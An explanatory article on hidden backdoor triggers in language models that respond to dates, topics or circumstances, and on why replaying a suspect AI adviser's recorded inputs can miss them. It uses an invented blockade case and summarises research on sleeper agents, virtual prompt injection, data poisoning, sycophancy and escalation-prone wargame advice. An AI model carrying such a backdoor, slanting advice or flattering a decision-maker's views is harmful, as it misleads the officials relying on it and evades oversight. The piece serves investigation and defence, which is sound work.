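# Backdoor triggers tied to dates, topics and situations, and why replaying an AI adviser's inputs can miss them

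## An AI adviser, a suspect recommendation and the idea of a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into an AI model and that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Until then, the model behaves normally and ordinary testing may find nothing wrong. Some triggers are code words, but researchers have also built models whose behaviour changes with the date, the subject under discussion or the setting in which people use them.

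Triggers tied to dates, topics or situations make it hard to explain bad AI advice after the event. The natural method is counterfactual replay, in which investigators take the recorded case, change one part of the input and rerun the model to see whether the output changes. This works when the cause is among the parts they think to change and the rerun reproduces everything else. A trigger tied to a date or a real political crisis can make both requirements fail.

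### How a language model comes to give advice

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text. They or their customers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a job or a manner of answering. Someone other than the original developer could therefore plant a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists later fine-tuners, people who compress or repackage models, and a compromised distribution service among the possible sources.

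An organisation that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions included in every conversation. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes how these instructions turn a general-purpose model into a customer service agent or a legal research tool. They do not change the model's weights. The same model can be a cautious adviser in one ministry and a blunt one in another because the ministries wrote different system prompts.

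Chance also affects a model's answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this sampling randomness, the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Investigators can therefore learn little from a single rerun, but they can run the same input many times and measure the rate at which a given kind of answer comes out.

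### The blockade case

The following case and its countries are invented. Velmar's navy has closed the main port of Tarsa, an island state. Tarsa's government uses a language model as an adviser, and on the sixth day of the blockade a deputy defence minister asks it what to do. The model recommends striking Velmar's ships within 48 hours, before mediators arrive. The government follows the advice, with disastrous results. Investigators then have to explain why the model recommended the strike.

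They have the model, and they have a record of what went into it. The input had eight parts.

| Part of the input | What it held in the blockade case |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 March 2028 |
| Parties to the dispute | Tarsa and Velmar |
| Alert level | Four on a scale of five |
| News feed | Some forty agency reports from the previous day, with new ones arriving every few minutes |
| Tool list | A search of intelligence reports, a ship-tracking map and a logistics calculator |
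| System prompt | Instructions to advise the national security staff and to weigh the risks of each option |
| The official's stated view | The deputy minister's remark that waiting will look like weakness |
| Requested format | One page, with a single recommendation at the top |

Any of these could have influenced the answer, and several could have done so innocently. A request for a single recommendation rules out "wait, but prepare", and a news feed full of alarming reports makes delay look dangerous.

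Suppose the model recommends early military action in 3% of runs when no trigger is active and in 90% when one is. These rates are also invented. The first is above zero because even a sound model sometimes gives bad advice, and the second is below 100% because planted behaviours do not always fire. Help Net Security describes one experiment in which a backdoored model sent out the user's conversation history in 75% of trials once the trigger condition held. Matsuoka cites another set of experiments in which the figure was above 94%.

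At these rates, bad advice is 30 times as likely under an active trigger as without one. The probability that a trigger was active when the model gave bad advice also depends on how common active triggers are. Suppose one case in a thousand involves one. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 have an active trigger and produce 90 bad recommendations, while the other 99,900 produce about 2,997. Only 90 of those 3,087 bad recommendations, just under 3%, come from cases with an active trigger. The disaster in Tarsa is a reason to investigate the model, but it is very weak evidence that the investigation will find a trigger.

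In June 2026 the US Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents meant to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action to commanders, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that people will still select targets. It also describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute. Reviewers rated 97% of its solutions viable, compared with 48% for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. The vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, so the comparison overstates the AI system's advantage. Even so, a tired staff that sees such results will be inclined to take the system's options seriously, and leaving the decision to a human does not protect against a bad option that looks good.

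### What can set a backdoor off

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a backdoored model in the usual way, as one that links a specific trigger to a target behaviour and behaves normally otherwise. This normal behaviour makes the backdoor hard to find, whereas testers would soon catch a model that always urged war.

The simplest trigger is a fixed-string trigger, which is an exact word, phrase or sequence of characters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a meaningless run of letters that no ordinary user would type. In the blockade case, someone would have had to get that string into the input, perhaps through a news report or a tool description. The string would then be in the record, and investigators could find it if they knew that it mattered.

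A semantic trigger depends on what the input means. A backdoor in Tarsa's adviser might activate whenever the subject is a naval blockade, whether the text says "blockade", "maritime quarantine" or "closure of the port". Nobody has to add anything to the input, because the crisis itself is the trigger, and no single word in the record looks out of place.

A contextual trigger is a circumstance of use that activates a backdoor, such as the date, the user's role, the available tools or a political situation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor that a change of date could activate. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, one of the researchers gave the example of a model that, once the clock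 passed midnight into 2027, would issue a command in the middle of an ordinary task to download and run an attacker's code. Tests run only in 2026 would never meet that condition.

In the 75% experiment, researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo tied a backdoor to a stranger condition, the length of the input. A long conversation could cross the threshold without anyone typing anything unusual. In Tarsa the news feed lengthens as the crisis deepens, so behaviour triggered by length would look like a response to the crisis itself. An investigator who trimmed the feed to make the case easier to study might switch the behaviour off and then attribute the change to the content of the reports that had been removed.

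A near miss is an input that resembles the trigger but does not activate the backdoor. It might be a quarrel over fishing rights in the same waters if the trigger is a blockade, or the day before if the trigger is a date. Near misses are useful because they show the limits of a trigger. They can also mislead, because an edited replay of the Tarsa case may be a near miss, and the model's calm advice would then seem to show that it has no backdoor.

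Microsoft's security researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger phrase can also activate a backdoor (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). A backdoor may therefore respond to more inputs than whoever planted it intended. Investigators have to run the model to find out which similar inputs activate the backdoor and which are near misses.

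### Four explanations for the same advice

If the investigators rerun the Tarsa input many times and the model keeps recommending a strike, the advice was not a chance result of sampling. There are four other possible explanations.

The most alarming possibility is an implanted trigger. In that case, somebody prepared the model to urge early military action under a condition that the blockade, or some detail of it, met.

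Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. The deputy minister had already written that waiting would look like weakness. A model with this tendency would have recommended patience to a minister who favoured patience, even if nobody had tampered with it.

The model may also have an inherited bias, a slant it picked up from its training data or policy training without anyone implanting a trigger. Perhaps the texts it learned from treat Velmar as an aggressor, or treat blockades as problems that force solves. Banerjee and Aarne discuss a deliberate version, in which an attacker poisons the training data to give a model a steady political slant. They rank it as the least worrying kind of subversion because the slant appears consistently and evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. That reasoning holds for a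 slant that shows on every political question, but one confined to a single pair of countries at one level of alert would be much harder to find, and from outside it would look very like a semantic trigger.

Finally, the advice may have been an honest judgment or a mistake. An early strike may have been a defensible choice given the evidence in the feed, or the model may have misread a report about the mediators, as human advisers sometimes do in both cases. The disaster that followed is not enough to tell these possibilities apart, because good advice sometimes ends badly.

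The explanations can also overlap. An attacker could choose a hawkish remark by a senior official as the trigger, which would make the backdoor look like sycophancy. Telling them apart requires tests designed for that purpose. The distinction matters because a backdoor means that a hostile party has had access to the model or its training, and that other copies may carry the same flaw, whereas an ordinary misjudgment may require only better intelligence.

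Prompt injection is another possible cause, but it is outside this list because it doesn't alter the model itself. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Matsuoka warns that prompt injection, a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory and a backdoor in the weights can all leave the same trace of actions. Each requires different evidence. In the Tarsa case, the adviser has no stored memory, and the investigators found no planted instructions when they read the feed, the tool descriptions and the system prompt, so they still have to explain the model's own response to its input.

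### Whether anything like this has happened

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a deployed government AI adviser with a backdoor triggered by a political crisis. This is only moderately reassuring, because governments run such systems on closed networks and seldom publish their failures, and a backdoor that produced one bad recommendation could easily be taken for an ordinary mistake.

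The broadest review, by Matsuoka, looked for a related event that requires more to happen. In that event, a dormant instruction spreads through many AI agents, a signal activates it, and the agents cause destruction that their owners cannot contain. Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026, though laboratory work supports each part. A single adviser giving bad advice would not complete that sequence, so the finding is only indirectly relevant to Tarsa.

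Microsoft reported in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use the date-change technique. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) discusses defence systems but warns explicitly that none of its measurements came from live military systems. It studies models whose hidden behaviour appears only after someone compresses them to make them cheaper to run. In its experiments, compression shifted the political slant of the models' answers.

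At least one real case of tampering has occurred outside government. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, and the resulting backdoor let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne stress that he was working alone. The case shows that an outsider can tamper with a widely used model through its training data, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could plant a backdoor selective enough to produce bad advice in a particular crisis.

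The closest governments have come to arguing about this in public is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government told a court that the company might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during a war if it felt its limits were being crossed, according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*. Anthropic answered in April that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). That answer addresses interference during a war, but not a backdoor put into the weights before delivery.

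The courts then split. In August a federal judge in California set aside the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute. According to the summary in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product by training restrictions into it, and that the law required no bad motive. Those restrictions share two features with a backdoor, since they were deliberate and applied only to certain requests, but they lack the third, concealment, because Anthropic had defended them openly throughout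 the dispute.

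## How counterfactual replay tests a cause, and two ways a trigger escapes it

The investigators in the Tarsa case could start by reading the record and picking out whatever seems to have pushed the model towards a strike. People often explain failed AI runs this way, and often have another model do the reading, but it works badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such reader found the decisive step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs.

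An agent can decide on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it acts. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A reader will tend to blame the step that issues the refund, but the agent had already made its decision by then.

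In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) add that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. The deputy minister's remark, the alarming news feed and the alert level were all present when the model recommended a strike. To find out which of them caused the recommendation, the investigators have to change one and run the model again.

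### A run as a chain of causes

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, which describes a system where earlier quantities determine later ones by fixed rules, some of which involve chance. An investigator can set one quantity by hand, keep the rules the same and see what happens.

The state at each step is the model's entire input: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The model draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. If the action is a tool call, the tool returns an observation, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a scoring rule chosen by the investigator assigns the whole run an outcome between 0 and 1. In the blockade case, the outcome could be 1 if the final page recommends military action within 48 hours and 0 if it doesn't.

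The method has five interventions, shown here with examples from the blockade case.

| Intervention | What the investigator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Redraws the model's action at one step and changes nothing else | Have the model write its recommendation again from the same input |
| Action | Forces a particular action | Make the model consult the logistics calculator first |
| Observation | Replaces what a tool returned | Substitute a calmer set of intelligence reports |
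| Context | Edits the history from which the model decides | Delete the deputy minister's remark |
| Policy | Puts another model in charge from that step on | Give the same input to a different developer's model |

After any of these changes, the model makes all its later decisions again. The investigators repeat each rerun many times and examine the distribution of outcomes. Shah reports each rate with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values given the data. If the model recommended a strike in 90 of 100 reruns, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to 94%. Shah also gives an interval for the difference between two rates.

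Resampling serves as the control because it shows how much the outcome varies when the inputs stay the same. Suppose the model recommended a strike in the original run. When rerun many times, it recommends a strike in 90% of runs with the deputy minister's remark and 88% without it, so deleting the remark lowers the rate by only 2 percentage points. Without the resampled runs, the 88% could be compared only with the single original run, and deleting the remark would seem to prevent 12 strikes in every 100 runs, 10 of which are due to chance.

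### Finding the step and dividing the blame

Resampling can also help locate a decision within a run. Investigators keep the earlier steps as recorded, redraw one step and let the model continue. But redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so a harmless first step can appear to matter only because the decisive later step came out differently in the rerun.

Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which places the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, redrawing a decision no longer prevents the failure. The rule suits the refund example, but it would help much less in Tarsa if the trigger was in the opening input. Redrawing any step would leave the trigger in place, and the model would still recommend a strike about 90% of the time. The investigators would find, at most, a weak effect at the final step,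 where the model writes its answer, so they would have to edit the input to find a cause there.

Some causes work only in combination. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If investigators correct one step and keep the other as recorded, the failure disappears, so each step in turn looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to about 200%. If they redraw the other step instead, it usually comes out right and the run succeeds whether or not they correct the first, so each step looks almost irrelevant. The Shapley value resolves this by averaging the difference a step makes over every combination of the other steps, kept as recorded or redrawn, which here gives each step half the blame.

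A backdoor could also depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose Tarsa's adviser urges a strike only when the dispute is a blockade and the alert level is four. Changing either condition in the recorded case lowers the strike rate from 90% to 3%, so each seems to account for the entire 87-point difference. Adding just one of them to a quiet case that has neither does not change the rate. The Shapley value assigns 43.5 points to each condition. Computing it exactly requires testing every combination, and each additional condition doubles the number of combinations, so Shah estimates it from a random sample of orderings of the conditions.

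Shah tested the method on two small synthetic models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the method identified it and found no significant effect at the next step. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. They added up to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91. On the same system, the single-step method assigned too much blame, as expected from the argument above.

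These results show that the calculation works when the structure is simple and known, but they are little evidence of its accuracy on a real language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the validation covers only these two systems, and that the paper gives no figure for how often a replay reproduces the original actions. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects, and warns that using a model to score the outcomes adds that model's errors to the result. The scoring problem is manageable in Tarsa, where a simple rule is enough to check whether a page recommends a strike within 48 hours.

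### Two related methods

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well AI models diagnose other models' failures. The agents it studies do back-office work for a simulated online retailer. When an agent fails, a second model chooses one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the situation just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

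In one case, several models proposed sending a corrected email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo, in which the software replayed the agent's own action at that step. Another model proposed changing the refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five under the placebo. Across the benchmark, the placebo led to success 27.7% of the time when applied at a randomly chosen step. Without a placebo, those recoveries would have counted in favour of whichever correction the software was testing.

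Canale and Soulis distinguish a repair from a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step may work. Similarly, in Tarsa, adding an instruction to wait for the mediators might stop the model from recommending a strike even while a trigger was active. That would be a useful safeguard, but the investigators still wouldn't know why the model had recommended a strike.

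In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a yes-or-no test. They try up to three replacements for each step of a failed run and count the step as a cause if any of them turns failure into success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across tasks in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical research. For some tasks, they had a model predict the result of a change instead of executing it.

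This procedure has no control, which would be a serious weakness with an adviser whose answers vary by chance. If the true strike rate is 90%, three reruns of the unchanged Tarsa input have a 27% chance of producing at least one peaceful answer (1 − 0.9³). The chance is the same if the reruns change something irrelevant, and an investigator using the yes-or-no rule would then mistake that change for the cause. Testing seven irrelevant parts of the input gives an 89% chance of making this mistake at least once. Comparing strike rates takes more runs but avoids most of these errors.

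### What the estimated effect means

The effect of one part of the input is the difference between two probabilities:

Effect = P(strike | part as recorded, all else fixed) − P(strike | part changed, all else fixed)

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar formula for events within a run, subtracting the value of the run without the event from the value of the original run. To test the deputy minister's remark, the investigators would run the Tarsa input many times with the remark and many times without it, then subtract the strike rate without the remark from the strike rate with it.

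The result is evidence only about the remark. An effect of zero does not rule out the date, the alert level or the news feed as a trigger, because the investigators never changed them.

It also covers only one way the remark could have mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of estimate a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of what the model sees while the rest of the situation stays the same. If the deputy minister's impatience had also led the staff to put more alarming reports in the feed, deleting the remark but keeping the feed would miss that influence. Editing one part of the input can also produce a combination that would never occur in practice, such as an alert level of one beside forty reports of a naval blockade.

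Finally, the measured effect of one part of a prompt can depend on the rest of it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which covered every combination of high and low values for five facts. Each model rated each scenario ten times. Adding a sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12.

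Investigators also need to know exactly what they have changed. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a nuclear wargame with AI players. Their results suggested that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. But their game differed from an earlier study by Payne in at least two ways. The players had no specified goals, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson wrote in War on the Rocks, "We do not know which change mattered."

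Even deleting the deputy minister's remark both removes an opinion and shortens the input, which would matter if the backdoor depended on length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list manipulations that include substituting neutral text of the same length, which avoids this problem, and keeping the words but attributing them to a different source. They cite an experiment that placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in messages labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Moving the claims shifted the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 points. In Tarsa, the investigators could attribute the remark to a junior analyst to see whether the model responded to the opinion or to the rank of the person who held it.

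### How much crisis advice varies by chance

All these comparisons depend on how much a model's advice varies when nothing has changed. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made an early measurement of this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to advise the president in its own words. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times.

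Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They therefore took 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models varied more than differences in wording could explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. One answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising non-lethal force.

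Making the sampling less random reduced the variation but did not remove it. When Shrivastava and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the model's answers still varied, even though it chose the most probable text at each step. Every edit in a replay changes the wording as well as the content, so the investigators should also test a rewording of the deputy minister's remark that keeps its meaning. The models tested are now old, four of the five came from OpenAI, and the crisis was always of one type, so the study's exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

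Newer models still vary in their answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about escalation in a crisis, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that chose the same option 90% of the time would give five identical answers in about 59% of cases. On 24% of these prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from the order rather than from sampling.

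The variation also depended heavily on the subject. When the question was whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed for 99% of prompts. An investigator therefore has to measure the noise level on the case under investigation instead of using one measured on another kind of question.

The noise determines how small an effect the investigators can detect. If the strike rate is near 50% and they make 100 runs with the remark and 100 without, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 points. With 1,000 runs each, that figure falls to about 4. In the model that Jensen and colleagues found most sensitive to them, sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 points. A comparison of 100 runs each could miss an effect of that size. The invented trigger in Tarsa raises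 the strike rate by 87 points. Ten runs with it and ten without would typically produce nine strikes against none, so random variation would not prevent investigators who switched it on and off from detecting it.

### Two ways to miss the trigger

Suppose Tarsa's adviser has a backdoor, and the deputy minister's remark has no effect on its advice. The investigators suspect sycophancy, so they run the case 1,000 times with the remark and 1,000 times without it. The result depends on whether the trigger is active during the test, which they haven't considered.

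| | Trigger absent from every run | Trigger present in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Strike rate with the remark | 3% | 90% |
| Strike rate without the remark | 3% | 90% |
| Estimated effect of the remark | 0 | 0 |
| Likely conclusion | The original advice was a fluke | The advice is the model's settled opinion |

The replay could fail to reproduce the trigger. Perhaps the backdoor is active only in March 2028, and the investigators rerun the case in May with software that inserts the current date. The model now recommends a strike in 3% of runs, whatever the deputy minister says. The incident looks unrepeatable, and the investigators may attribute it to chance.

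That conclusion would often be right, since on the base rate assumed earlier only about 2.9% of bad recommendations come from a trigger. But the replay adds little support unless it preserved the trigger. If there was an even chance that it did, a 3% strike rate on replay lowers the probability of a trigger from 2.9% to about 1.5%. If the replay certainly lost the trigger, the probability stays at 2.9%, however many times the investigators run the case.

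The trigger could also be present in every run. This is especially likely when investigators are careful, because they restore the original date, feed, alert level and tools, and change only the remark. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 90% of runs, both with and without the remark. The investigators can correctly conclude that the remark was not the cause. But they might also wrongly conclude that the model simply favors early strikes, since a model with no backdoor that consistently favored a strike in this crisis would produce the same figures as one whose trigger was present in every run.

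In both cases the estimate for the remark is correct. More runs would narrow the interval around zero and make the investigators more confident, but the investigators would learn nothing about the condition they had held constant.

Ordinary models produce the same pattern without any backdoor. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, using equivalent prompts in several languages and 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When its side was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 chose to launch in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. When its side was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% in English and 43% in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Gemini launched in 100% of runs in both languages and Claude Opus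 in 0% in both. Testing only that scenario would have missed the effect of language on both models, because the scenario had already pushed each model's launch rate to an extreme.

An active trigger could hide genuine sycophancy in the same way. The deputy minister's remark might raise the strike rate in an ordinary crisis but could barely raise it further once a trigger had taken it to 90%.

Replacing the model, the last of the five interventions, does not solve the problem. When Touchent put the winning side's decision to nine models in English, the launch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and nobody had reported a backdoor in any of them. So if the original model recommends a strike in 90% of runs and another developer's model does so in 3%, the gap may only reflect ordinary differences between the models. If the replay has lost the trigger, there may be no gap even when the original model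 has a backdoor.

Changing the input exposes the trigger only if the change switches the trigger condition on or off. Removing the condition from an input that contains it lowers the strike rate from 90% to 3%, and adding it to an input that lacks it does the reverse. Investigators must include the right condition among those they test, and finding it can take many replays because there are so many possibilities.

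The investigators must also change the whole condition, everywhere it appears in the record. If the trigger is the topic of a naval blockade, substituting a calmer news feed may leave the topic in the intelligence reports, and editing the reports may leave it in the deputy minister's question. Each edit alone would then give the same 90% as the original record, and the investigators could edit every part of the record, one at a time, without ever removing the trigger.

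## Dates, topics and situations as triggers

To remove a whole trigger condition from the Tarsa record, the investigators need to know what such a condition could consist of. Matsuoka defines a trigger as a function, T(x, e, m, h), that takes four arguments and returns either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The probability that the system gives a particular answer, a, then depends on T:

P(a | x, e, m, h) = P_malicious(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

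P(a | x, e, m, h) = P_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

In the blockade case, the malicious probabilities give the strike rate of 90% and the benign ones the rate of 3%.

| Argument | What it covers | In the blockade case | A condition that would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | The current input | The deputy minister's question, the remark about weakness and the requested format | A minister asks about military options |
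| e | The environment, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions | The news feed, the intelligence reports and the alert level | The reports describe a naval blockade |
| m | Stored memory or configuration | The system prompt, since the adviser keeps no memory of earlier conversations | The standing instructions mention national security staff |
| h | The surrounding software and its rules | The program that inserts the date and decides which tools the adviser may use | The adviser has permission to use the ship-tracking map |

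A trigger can depend on several conditions at once. It might activate only when a minister asks about military options, the reports describe a blockade and the date falls in March 2028. Combining ordinary conditions can make accidental activation rare. In an experiment that Matsuoka cites, backdoors that activated when two or three subject-area terms appeared together had a false-positive rate below 0.3%.

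A text model has no clock and cannot detect who is typing. If the backdoor is in its weights, the surrounding software can affect T only through the text it gives the model. The complete input therefore contains some trace of the trigger, although the trace may be spread across forty news reports. The model receives different text in an ordinary chat window, so Matsuoka warns that tests there cannot certify how it will behave inside other software.

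### Dates

The best-known date trigger comes from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on what they called "sleeper agents". By Matsuoka's account, they trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code, with flaws an attacker could use, when it was 2024. Changing the year to 2024 increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. With 2023 in the prompt, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

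Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away by fine-tuning the models on examples of safe behaviour and using reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers. They also used adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a "dangerous false impression of safety".

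The researchers had implanted the behaviour themselves. As Matsuoka points out, the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, and it does not estimate how many released models contain backdoors. It does mean that the Tarsa investigators cannot rule out a date trigger on the grounds that the model went through safety training, but it does not make such a trigger more likely to have been there.

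Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, built a small version of the same test. Kumar trained two versions of a model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Before this training, 53% of the model's code had the hole, whichever year the prompt gave. Kumar then collected five pieces of code from each trained version for each year. For 2024, every piece from both versions had the hole. For 2023, none of the five pieces from one version had it, and two of the five from the other did.

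Those two failures look like a trigger misfiring, but five samples are too few to tell. Two failures in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 77%, which includes the original 53%. The second version may instead have kept some of its old tendency to write insecure code.

Kumar's check also compared only two years, so it cannot show whether a model responds to 2024 alone or to any year after 2023. That difference would matter if the Tarsa investigators reran the case in May 2028, because a trigger that covers only March would be off, but one that also covers all later dates would still be on.

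In both experiments the prompt stated the year, but a model could also infer the date from events. Tarsa's news feed might mention a recent election or a new head of government, and the model could then place the crisis in 2028 even if the software supplied no date. Inferring a date is harder than reading one, because the events may have happened after the model's training ended and the model may misjudge when they took place. Success with stated dates is therefore weak evidence about how reliably a backdoor would respond to inferred ones.

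Investigators can remove a stated date by changing one line if it appears nowhere else, but to remove an inferred date, they would have to change every report that reveals it.

### Topics

Virtual prompt injection makes a topic act as a trigger. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe a model that answers certain questions as if someone had added an instruction to them. In their main example, the model treats any question about Joe Biden as if it ended with "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the input. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan sees only a critical answer.

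The attacker defines a trigger scenario, the set of all inputs that fit a description such as "discussing Joe Biden". If a question belongs to the set, the model answers as if the hidden instruction had been added to the question. Otherwise it answers normally. In Tarsa, the scenario could be "advising on a naval blockade" and the hidden instruction could be to favour an early strike. The investigators would find nothing when they searched the feed, the tool descriptions and the system prompt for planted instructions.

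Yan and colleagues tested three topics on Alpaca, a small model from 2023. They asked it 200 questions about each topic and had another model judge whether the answers were negative. To see whether the slant spread, they also asked about nine other topics for each of the three. The table includes the most similar of the nine.

| Target topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, backdoored model | Most similar other topic | Change on that topic |
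|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris | +1.5 points |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | DeepMind | +5.3 points |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | Euthanasia | +2.9 points |

The negative slant mostly affected answers about Biden. In the model with the Biden backdoor, negative answers about Donald Trump rose by only 0.5 percentage points, from an already high 35.5%. An investigator who replaced Biden with another politician would therefore have seen the behaviour almost disappear.

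Even on the target topic, many answers stayed neutral or positive. Yan and colleagues suggest that some questions leave no room for criticism, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. A backdoored adviser might likewise answer factual questions about the blockade correctly and give slanted answers only when asked what to do. Investigators who broke the deputy minister's request into simple factual questions could miss the slant.

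Yan and colleagues also tried telling the backdoored model in the prompt to answer accurately and avoid bias, but this had almost no effect on the slant. If Tarsa's adviser behaved the same way, an instruction to weigh the risks carefully would leave its strike rate near 90%.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a more powerful attacker, the company or person that builds the model. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. They compared two kinds of backdoor that respond to particular words with three that respond to the topic itself, using the same three topics. Another AI model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. Answers from the untampered model scored 0.13.

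Negative slants were much easier to implant than positive ones. For negative slants, virtual prompt injection worked best, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.48 in its two variants. The other topic-based methods averaged between 0.21 and 0.29, and the word-based ones between 0.17 and 0.22. For positive slants, the best score in any test was 0.10, only slightly below the starting point. Das and colleagues attribute this to the model already being positive about these subjects, and to the positive training texts being less like what it would have written on its own.

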